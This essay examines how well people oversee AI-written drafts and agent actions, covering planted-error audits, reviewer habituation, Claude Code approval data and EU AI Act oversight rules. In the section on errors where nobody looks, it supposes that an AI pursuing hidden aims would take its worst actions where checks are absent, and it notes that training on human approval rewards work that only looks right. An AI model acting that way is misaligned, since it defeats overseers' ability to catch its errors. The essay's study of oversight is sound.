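When the stakes are lower, it takes fewer clean drafts to justify skipping a full check. In Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers, a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error, and about 67 clean drafts would be enough to rule out a rate that high. The AI that wrote the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 of them, which puts its error rate below about 2.1%. Lijo concludes that it would have been safe to skip the review, "but only because someone counted". The 2.1% bound is a little too low, because many of the briefs used the same companies' filings.

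Good drafts can easily fail this test. If the true error rate is 0.4%, less than half the threshold, there is only a 24% chance that all 352 drafts will be clean. A firm that finds one error must check about 560 drafts in total and find no second error to make the same claim. If the checkers catch only half the errors, finding none in 352 drafts shows only that the error rate is below about 1.7%.

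A model update restarts the count, because the 352 drafts are evidence about one model doing one kind of task with one set of instructions. The new model may be better on average but worse at, say, reading footnotes, and the old drafts can't rule that out. Rewriting the instructions or moving from company briefs to loan files also restarts the count.

This makes small samples almost useless for the purpose. A firm that checks 20 drafts a month needs nearly 18 months to check 352, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out about five months apart. The firm can instead keep its old tasks with their verified answers and run each new model on them. This is much faster than checking new drafts from scratch, although future tasks may differ from the old ones.

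### Fake weapons in airport luggage

Airports already plant errors on a large scale. Real bombs and guns are so rare in luggage that screeners can come to expect none, and they almost never find out how well they are doing. Many airports use *threat image projection*, in which software merges a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener spots it and gives feedback. Missing a fake does no harm because the weapon isn't in the bag.

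Mixing fake threats into the images that airport screeners check makes targets less rare, gives screeners regular feedback, and measures their performance. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who find too few of the fakes to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

The fakes aren't always convincing. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. After adjusting for how they chose the images, they estimated that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. Screeners interviewed beforehand gave the example of a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. These problems affected 65% of the images of loose items in trays but only 8% of the images of bags.

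Screeners at this airport found 88% of the fakes, but such a score can overstate how well they find real weapons. If screeners always spotted the 34% rated unrealistic but found only 60% of the rest, they would score 74%, although they would probably find only about 60% of real weapons. The raters knew that every image contained a fake, so they may have noticed flaws they would miss at work. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the system still serves its purpose, but their study didn't test whether it helps screeners find real weapons.

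### Planting errors in briefs and filings

A version for documents could work in much the same way. Software would pick a few drafts at random, save the originals, and change one thing in each. The changes should resemble mistakes that AI makes. In financial briefs, Lijo planted figures from the wrong quarter, year-to-date figures in place of quarterly ones, and margins calculated from the wrong number. In a legal draft, the software could alter a quotation or cite a real case for a point it doesn't support. Deleting the mention of a lawsuit from a brief would test whether reviewers notice omissions.

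Reviewers should know that some drafts contain planted errors, but not which drafts. When a reviewer approves one of these drafts, the system holds it back and reveals the error. Someone then restores the original text and looks for anything the reviewer wrote because of the error, such as a new sentence about strong revenue growth.

Planting errors takes little time. If a firm plants errors in ten of its 200 drafts a month, and each takes 30 minutes to plant, remove and double-check, the work takes five hours a month. After six months the firm has 60 results. If reviewers caught 45 of them, their true catch rate is probably between 63% and 84%. That is useful for judging the whole team, but with six reviewers there are only about ten results each, too few to judge reviewers individually.

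The firm needs a very reliable way to remove planted errors before it releases drafts. Suppose 10% of its 2,400 drafts a year contain a genuine error, and the programme raises the catch rate from 75% to 80%. Reviewers would then catch 12 more genuine errors a year. But they would still miss 24 of the 120 planted errors, so if the firm released those drafts unchanged, the programme would add twice as many errors as it prevented.

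A planted error that reached a court would also be harder to excuse than an ordinary mistake, because the firm put it there on purpose. Planting errors in copies of old filings that nobody will send out would be safer, but reviewers may recognise the copies or take them less seriously.

### Limits, rotation and alerts

The most direct answer to overload is to limit how much each person reviews. In the earlier example, a reviewer who went from 20 drafts a day to 80 caught half the share of errors they had caught before. A limit of 20 protects the quality of those reviews, but the other 60 drafts have to wait or go to someone else. If the firm lets them skip review instead, as happened with many changes at the software company that tripled its output, more errors may get through than without the limit. Limiting the number of drafts also encourages people to combine short drafts into long ones,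 so a limit on words or checkable claims would be better.

Yu and colleagues, who studied the code reviewers whose approval rates rose with experience, suggest three measures against habituation:

- rotating reviewers, so that nobody handles too large a share of AI-written changes
- having a second person inspect long runs of approvals
- showing reviewers how their own approval rate has changed, alongside the defects that later turned up.

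They didn't test any of these.

Rotation replaces a jaded reviewer with someone who may know less about the work. Suppose habituation has cut a reviewer's checking time from 12.3 minutes to 6.3, which lowers the catch rate from 91% to 72%. A newcomer spends the full 12.3 minutes but takes seven minutes on average to find an error, compared with five for the previous reviewer. The newcomer catches 83%, so the switch is worthwhile. If the newcomer instead takes ten minutes on average, the catch rate is 71% and the switch gains nothing.

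What reviewers rotate to may also matter. The reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study became more approving of several AI agents at once. If habituation explains this, switching reviewers to drafts from a different AI tool may not help much, and they may need a break from AI drafts altogether.

It is hard to choose how many approvals in a row should trigger an alert. A careful reviewer who rightly approves 95% of drafts has a 36% chance of approving the next 20 in a row, so an alert after 20 approvals would often flag good work. The chance of approving the next 100 in a row is only 0.6%, but an alert set there would take a week to catch someone who rubber-stamps 20 drafts a day. Reviewers can also avoid the alert by asking for a trivial change now and then.

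An alert is therefore best treated as a reason to look again. If 10% of the drafts in a run contain errors and the first reviewer caught none, a careful second reviewer who checks 20 drafts at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one error.

### Drafts that are easier to check

Reviewers short of time tend to skip the checks that take longest, so making those checks faster helps with both overload and deadlines. A link from each figure to the right table in the filing could save much of the time they take.

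When an AI revises a draft that someone has already checked, as happened with the Louisiana filing, software that marks every change lets the reviewer concentrate on those changes.

Source links and marked changes help reviewers, but both can mislead. An AI can link a claim to a real passage that doesn't support it, and a hurried reviewer may take the link as proof. When changes are marked, reviewers may overlook unmarked text that those changes have made wrong, such as a conclusion based on a revenue figure the AI has since corrected.

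The evidence that such aids work is promising but limited. Highlighting suspicious words seemed to help in the translation experiment, but the groups were very small.

### When explanations backfire

AI tools can also explain their answers, which ought to help people judge them. A field experiment from 2024, led by Harvard Business School, suggests that explanations can make people less critical. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, had 228 people screen 48 entries to a global health competition. Of these, 72 were staff, judges or affiliates of the organiser, MIT Solve, and 156 were students or recent graduates. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale:

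| Decisions that matched the AI's | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Entries the AI rejected | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| Entries the AI passed | 78% | 88% | 88% |

Most of the extra agreement came from the recommendation itself. The rationale mattered mainly when the AI rejected an entry on subjective grounds, such as its overall quality. In those cases, the rationale made people 12 percentage points more likely to follow the AI. Experts and students responded similarly.

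Following the AI more often is harmful only when the AI is wrong. In *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, an ESSEC Knowledge podcast, co-author Charles Ayoubi discusses good entries that the AI wrongly rejected. People overrode these rejections about 80% of the time when they saw only the AI's recommendation, but 40% when they also saw its rationale.

That large drop probably depends on very few entries. Across all 28 entries the AI rejected, the rationale cut overrides only from about 40% to 35%. If it had no effect on overrides of the AI's correct rejections, a drop from 80% to 40% on three or four entries would explain the whole change.

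A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that people given AI recommendations, with or without rationales, made better decisions than people without AI help, but that adding rationales brought no further improvement. The newest version, quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, finds that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales.

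The time limit may have contributed. The screening tool showed a countdown of two and a half minutes per entry, and the AI wrote about 200 words on each of five criteria. Reading all five rationales would take more than four minutes at average speed, so people who read them had less time for the entry. Reviewers with more time might be harder to sway.

Other studies suggest that explanations often help little, but the evidence that they do harm is mixed. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained itself fluently and 37.5% when it gave only a confidence score, but the differences between the four types of support tested were no longer statistically significant after the researchers revised their analysis. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026),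 Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues found that written explanations somewhat increased reliance on the AI without making people much more accurate than the AI's predictions alone.

Explanations seem to help most when the reviewer can check them. A reviewer can use a link to page 47 of a filing to find errors in a draft, while a fluent paragraph about why the draft is right mostly gives them reasons to agree. The reviewer's expertise may also matter. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe (2026) describes research on skin cancer diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to AI help even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors.

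A useful explanation doesn't help if people ignore it. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants undervalued explanations that would have made their decisions more accurate.

### Answering first and forced pauses

Another way to reduce deference is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's. In the medicine puzzles by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure followed flawed advice less often when they had to answer before seeing it, but they took about a third longer and scored about the same.

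Before reading the AI's brief, a reviewer could spend five minutes listing what it should cover and what they expect it to conclude. The list is one of the few defences against omissions, because a reviewer who has written "pending lawsuits" will notice if the draft doesn't mention any. Writing a whole brief first would use up most of the time the AI saves.

It helps to let reviewers say they don't know. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes an experiment using film questions the AI nearly always got wrong. People without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined only 6% and were right less often. A reviewer who records "not sure" before seeing the draft's answer at least has a reason to look it up.

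People can still abandon their first answer. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), 50 specialists in working out cause and effect from data analysed a dataset with an AI agent. For each of several decisions, the researchers randomly chose which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When they had already taken a side, the agent's preference changed their likelihood of switching by about 53 percentage points. Deferring to the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, since both options were reasonable, but the result suggests that a first answer offers limited protection against an AI that argues well.

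The same experiment casts doubt on asking reviewers to justify each approval in writing. When the specialists were asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers. A written reason that seems thoughtful may therefore come straight from the AI.

A simpler option is to lock the approval button on a 6,000-word report for 20 minutes, about how long a fast reader would need. This would stop the four-minute approvals described earlier, but a reviewer could still answer emails until the button unlocks. In earlier experiments on rare targets, forcing people to slow down didn't help them find more. Experienced reviewers would probably resent the wait, especially for reports they already know well. At 20 minutes per report, a reviewer with four hours a day could approve at most 12, so the firm would have to accept a lower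 volume or hire more people.

### AI as the first reviewer

Having an AI review drafts before a person does is attractive because the AI can check every one without getting bored. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that both former journal editors and an AI judge usually preferred AI reviews of unpublished papers to reviews by well-paid experts. These preferences are good evidence that the AI reviews were useful, but they don't measure how many of the papers' errors the reviews found.

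How many errors an AI reviewer catches depends heavily on whether it opens the sources. In Lijo's experiment, the reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors when it could look up one figure, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which covered the whole brief. Checking everything is wasteful if the drafts are already good. When the reviewer checked 20 unaltered briefs by a cheaper model, it looked up every figure and found nothing to correct. Drafting with the cheaper model and then reviewing cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

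The human's response can matter as much as the AI's ability. Suppose ten out of 100 drafts contain an error, which takes a person five minutes to find on average, and the AI catches 64% of them, as the best system did with software bugs that human reviewers had missed:

| Illustration | Errors that get through per 100 drafts |
|---|---|
| Human only, six minutes per draft | 3.0 |
| AI first, then a human for six minutes | 1.1 |
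| AI first, then a human for three minutes | 2.0 |
| AI first, then a human for three minutes, with the remaining errors twice as hard to find | 2.7 |
| AI first, then a human who doesn't check | 3.6 |

In the last row, adding an AI reviewer makes the result worse than human review alone. The fourth row shows what happens when the AI tends to miss the same errors that people do. An AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the AI that wrote the draft. Using a different company's model might help, but only if it makes different mistakes.

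People can reasonably check somewhat less after a good AI review. In this example, the AI cuts the error rate from 10% to 3.6%, which lowers the best human checking time from 12.3 minutes to 7.2. It is unclear whether people cut back further than that. At the software company, AI reviews became much more common while human reviews with comments became rarer, but the growing workload could also explain that. A firm could test this by planting errors in its drafts, hiding the AI's comments on a random half until the human has finished, and comparing how many planted errors people catch in each half.

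It may also help to give an AI reviewer the draft and its sources without any claims about how reliable the drafter is. Lijo's AI reviewer checked less when told that the drafter rarely made errors, even with a warning that the claim was unverified. He cites research on AI code review in which removing misleading background information restored the reviewers' ability to find problems, while warning them about it didn't.

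The AI's comments can also be too directive. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes a study in which chess players performed worse after following AI signals that told them what to do, even though the recommendations were highly accurate. Reviewing a brief is very different from playing chess, but an AI that rewrites a paragraph could similarly leave the reviewer responsible for an argument they don't fully understand. If the AI instead points to the doubtful claim and its source, the reviewer has to work out the correction and has a reason to open the filing.

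## What this means for human oversight of more capable AI

Most of the remedies so far assume that reviewers will recognise an error if they look in the right place. That is true of a wrong revenue figure, but if an AI agent spends a day building a financial forecast, the error may be a poor assumption from the first hour that shaped everything after it. Recognising that the assumption is poor can take as much expertise as building the forecast.

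AI systems are also taking on longer jobs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites estimates of the longest software tasks AI can complete from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The limit rose from tasks that take a person about four minutes in March 2024 to tasks that take 12 hours two years later. METR counts a task as within reach if the AI succeeds half the time, so AI isn't necessarily reliable at these longer jobs.

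A longer job can also contain more errors even if each step is more reliable. With a 1% chance of error per claim, the 45-claim brief in the earlier example contains 0.45 errors on average. A 2,000-step job with a 0.1% chance of error per step contains two on average.

### When a better AI needs more checking

In Lijo's model, a lower error rate is a reason to check less. But the remaining errors may take longer to find, partly because people tend to overlook rare ones, and a missed error may do more harm once people trust AI with more important work. The table combines these changes, using invented numbers and assuming that an error takes ten minutes to fix once found:

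| Drafts with an error | Average time to find an error | Cost of a missed error | Best checking time | Drafts approved with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 minutes | 10 hours | 12 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 25 minutes | 10 hours | None | 1% |
| 1% | 25 minutes | 100 hours | 22 minutes | 0.42% |
| 1% | 25 minutes | 1,000 hours | 79 minutes | 0.04% |

In the second row, the AI makes a tenth as many errors as in the first, but slightly more get through because looking for them is no longer worthwhile. In the last row, errors are as rare as in the second, but the reviewer should check for more than six times as long as in the first. When errors are this rare and hard to find, the reviewer should check for longer than 12 minutes only if a missed error causes a loss of more than about 68 hours.

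Even ideal checking leaves more harm when errors are harder to find. The average loss from missed errors is five minutes per draft in the first row and 25 minutes in the last two rows, although fewer errors get through in those two.

Reviewers can see that the AI has a good record, but they usually have to guess how long the remaining errors take to find and how much harm they would do. So they will probably respond mainly to the record and check less.

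### Errors where nobody looks

In the model, every minute of checking is equally likely to find a remaining error, but real reviewers have habits, such as checking the figures in a report and never opening its appendix. In Lijo's experiment with over-trusting AI reviewers, for all 16 errors that got through, the reviewer hadn't looked up any line that would have exposed the error.

Suppose 2% of drafts contain an error, and half of those errors are in places the reviewer never looks. With the model's recommended 4.3 minutes of checking, errors would get through in 1.4% of drafts, compared with 0.85% if the reviewer looked everywhere. Doubling the checking time would lower the first rate only to 1.2%, but the second to 0.36%.

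Better AI could make this problem worse. Developers can fix the errors that users notice and report, and training an AI on human approval also rewards work that looks right. If errors in the places reviewers usually check fell from 9% of drafts to 1%, while errors elsewhere stayed at 1%, the overall error rate would fall from 10% to 2%. But the share of errors in places nobody checks would rise from a tenth to half. No study described here has measured whether this is happening.

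Past audits can't rule out rubber-stamping if the auditors share the reviewers' habits. Checking 352 clean drafts shows only that errors the auditors could find are rare. An independent expert could help by redoing a few jobs from the original sources and comparing the results.

An AI that pursued aims its users didn't share would be even harder to oversee, because it would have a reason to take its worst actions where nobody checks. The model's percentages would then be of little use.

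### How Anthropic's staff supervise Claude

Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines of code, and Anthropic considers it conservative, partly because its records miss some of Claude's work.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. A colleague who used to spend an hour a day reviewing that engineer's code would now need eight hours at the same pace. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck.

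An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. People had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third is useful, but the rest would still have got through. The article doesn't say how many changes a person still reads, or how closely.

Anthropic reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year earlier. This could mean that Claude's work has improved, that engineers look less closely, or both. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks, which rose by 50 percentage points in six months to 76%, has a similar weakness. A session counts as successful if another instance of Claude judges that Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. That instance may notice some errors the engineer missed,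 but a session with an error that neither notices can still count as a success.

One employee hadn't written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These are individual remarks, but they fit Bainbridge's concern that supervisors lose the skills they need once they stop doing the work.

### Approving an agent's actions

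Besides writing drafts, an AI agent can run commands that delete files or send data elsewhere, so a review of the finished work may come too late. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked users for permission before taking such actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests.

Anthropic suggests that many reviewers approve by reflex. Their approval rate is weak evidence for this, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only one in 100 deserved refusal.

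A test with planted commands gives much stronger evidence. A research company hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the detection formula, cutting checking time by almost three-quarters would produce the same fall.

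Fifty safe requests don't justify such a large cut in scrutiny if the files matter. By the rule of three, they show only that fewer than about 6% of requests are dangerous. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have done them little harm. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case the drop would overstate the effect of repetition.

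Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off its requests for approval or told it not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections probably happen because users changed their minds, not because the plan was wrong, but people seem to pay more attention to one substantial decision than to hundreds of small ones.

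Anthropic published these self-reported figures to explain why it was making automated approval the default for many subscribers, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Newer users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the period from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for newer users.

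Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise, with experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. That could improve supervision, because people who aren't constantly answering requests have more time to think about where the work is heading. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favorable account, describing experienced users as not intervening much more often.

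The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful monitoring than it seems. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares are the same for all users, corrective interruptions rose from about 1.6% of turns among new users to 2.9% among experienced users. Experienced users may also give Claude longer jobs. If their turns last twice as long, they interrupt slightly less often per hour than new users.

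The most experienced users are also unusual. The automatic approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start, so the comparison may not show how a typical user changes. Anthropic also acknowledges that harder tasks or the product's default settings could explain some of the results.

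A fairer test would plant errors in the same users' work over several months and record the share they stop before harm is done. If that share held steady while they approved more actions automatically, their supervision would have become more efficient. If it fell, their extra interruptions wouldn't have made up for the manual approvals they skipped.

Claude also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when Claude recognises that it is unsure, but it won't ask when it is confident and wrong.

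The findings may not apply to other professions. Anthropic notes that software is comparatively easy to test, whereas checking work in law, medicine or finance can take significant effort. A lawyer who watches an agent write a brief still has to read the ruling to tell whether the agent has misused a case.

### Human oversight in law

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most AI-drafted reports and articles probably fall outside this category. *Article 14*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires the provider to supply the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, a term the article uses.

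A stricter rule applies to certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The second check adds little if the person doing it relies on the first reviewer's judgment.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a law amending the Act took effect on 27 July. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those embedded in products until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new schedule covers the part of the Act that includes Article 14.

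The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides whether a reviewer has 20 files or 200. The paper also discusses how hard it is to enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias. Awareness may not change much anyway, since a warning made little difference to Lijo's AI reviewers, though people might respond differently.

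The UK data protection guidance described earlier focuses more on what the reviewer did. The recruiting manager in its example could have a working override button, the kind of control Article 14 requires, and still rubber-stamp the red rejections.

### Evidence that a reviewer could and did say no

To show that reviewers could overrule an AI, a firm needs evidence that they saw its output before it took effect, had enough time to check it, had access to the sources, and didn't need permission to reject it. The firm should also look at what happened to reviewers who rejected output. If managers reversed most of those rejections or criticised the reviewers for delays, the reviewers had little real authority.

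To show that its reviewers overruled the AI when they should have, a firm needs to keep the AI's original output, the reviewer's decision and the reason for it. Someone else should then judge a sample of cases without knowing what the reviewer decided. A high number of overrides isn't enough evidence, because the reviewer may have rejected the wrong outputs.

A record with no overrides becomes harder to interpret as AI improves. Suppose a reviewer who catches half of all errors handles 1,000 cases. If 2% of the outputs are wrong, the chance that the reviewer overrules none of them is 0.004%, so a record with no overrides strongly suggests rubber-stamping. If 0.1% are wrong, the chance is 61%, and the same record is weak evidence of it. The firm would then need to plant errors to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything.

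### Does a required reviewer just take the blame?

Requiring human review can make it easier to use a bad system. Suppose a government agency can't justify letting an AI refuse benefits on its own, so it adds an employee who has to approve 300 refusals a day and tells the public that a person makes every decision. When a refusal turns out to be wrong, the agency blames the employee, who never had time to examine the case.

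Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says, "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses researcher Ben Green's proposal to move from human to institutional oversight. An institution would have to justify and evaluate its use of an AI system, and the decision would go through democratic review and approval.

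The planted-command test supports this criticism. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions approves the other 86.4% and would be easy to blame for them. But holding a person responsible is sometimes fair, as with the lawyer in *Flycatcher*, who could probably have spotted a fake case within minutes.

The criticism therefore applies best when the reviewer had no realistic chance of catching the error. One way to test this is to give capable reviewers the same cases, with the same information and time limit. If they also miss most of the errors, the fault lies in how the institution set up the review, and disciplining one employee won't fix it.

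Green's proposal deals with that problem before anyone uses the system. Democratic approval suits a government agency better than a law firm, but a firm could still have to show that its AI and its reviewers work well together. Someone would still need to check whether the system keeps working afterwards.

### When less review is the right answer

If only one draft in 1,000 contains an error, and missing it wastes ten hours, reviewing all 1,000 for 12 minutes each would take 200 hours and save at most ten. A law that required this would waste people's time, and reviewers would probably stop paying attention anyway. Some evidence also suggests that review can thin without an obvious drop in quality. At the software company that set out to double its engineers' productivity, He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later undid.

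This argument is strong for routine work with a low, measured error rate, but much weaker when a missed error would be very expensive. In the last row of the table, a firm could stop checking only if fewer than 0.04% of drafts contained an error, and showing this would take about 7,200 clean drafts. A reviewer would need about two hours per draft to have a 99% chance of finding an error, which adds up to over 14,000 hours, or roughly seven years of full-time work for one person. The developer would probably have replaced the model long before then.

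If thousands of firms use the same model, the same error, such as a mistaken assumption about a tax rule, could also appear in all their reports at once. A firm that sees only its own drafts might reasonably decide to stop checking, even though the combined damage would justify much more checking than any one firm does.

### Fewer decisions, examined properly

A third approach is to have people concentrate on audits and the most serious decisions instead of approving everything, while AI does more of the routine checking. Anthropic argues against rules that require a person to approve every action, because they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells AI agents and would benefit from looser rules, but the testers' poor performance supports its point.

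Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its service for developers are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day takes about eight irreversible ones. A reviewer would need 83 minutes to spend five seconds on every action, but only 40 minutes to spend five minutes on each irreversible one, which is long enough to check who an email is going to and whether it should be sent.

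Those eight actions are hard to identify in advance. Claude produced the 0.8% estimate by classifying the actions itself, and it may have missed some that only look harmless. Humans also seem to be least involved in the most complex work. They were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, and Anthropic thinks these figures may be too high.

Random audits can reveal common errors, but they are bad at stopping rare disasters. If one job in 10,000 contains a disastrous mistake and a firm audits 1% of its jobs at random, there is a 99% chance that it won't audit that job. Limiting what the agent can do without permission is safer for such risks. AI checking can cover every job, but Anthropic's AI reviewer would have missed about two-thirds of the bugs behind past incidents.

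Even so, this approach has the best support of the three, as long as the firm moves the time saved to audits and difficult decisions. If 20 reviewers each save an hour a day on routine approvals, the firm frees 100 hours a week. If it uses all of those hours to produce more drafts, it has cut review without finding out whether that was safe.
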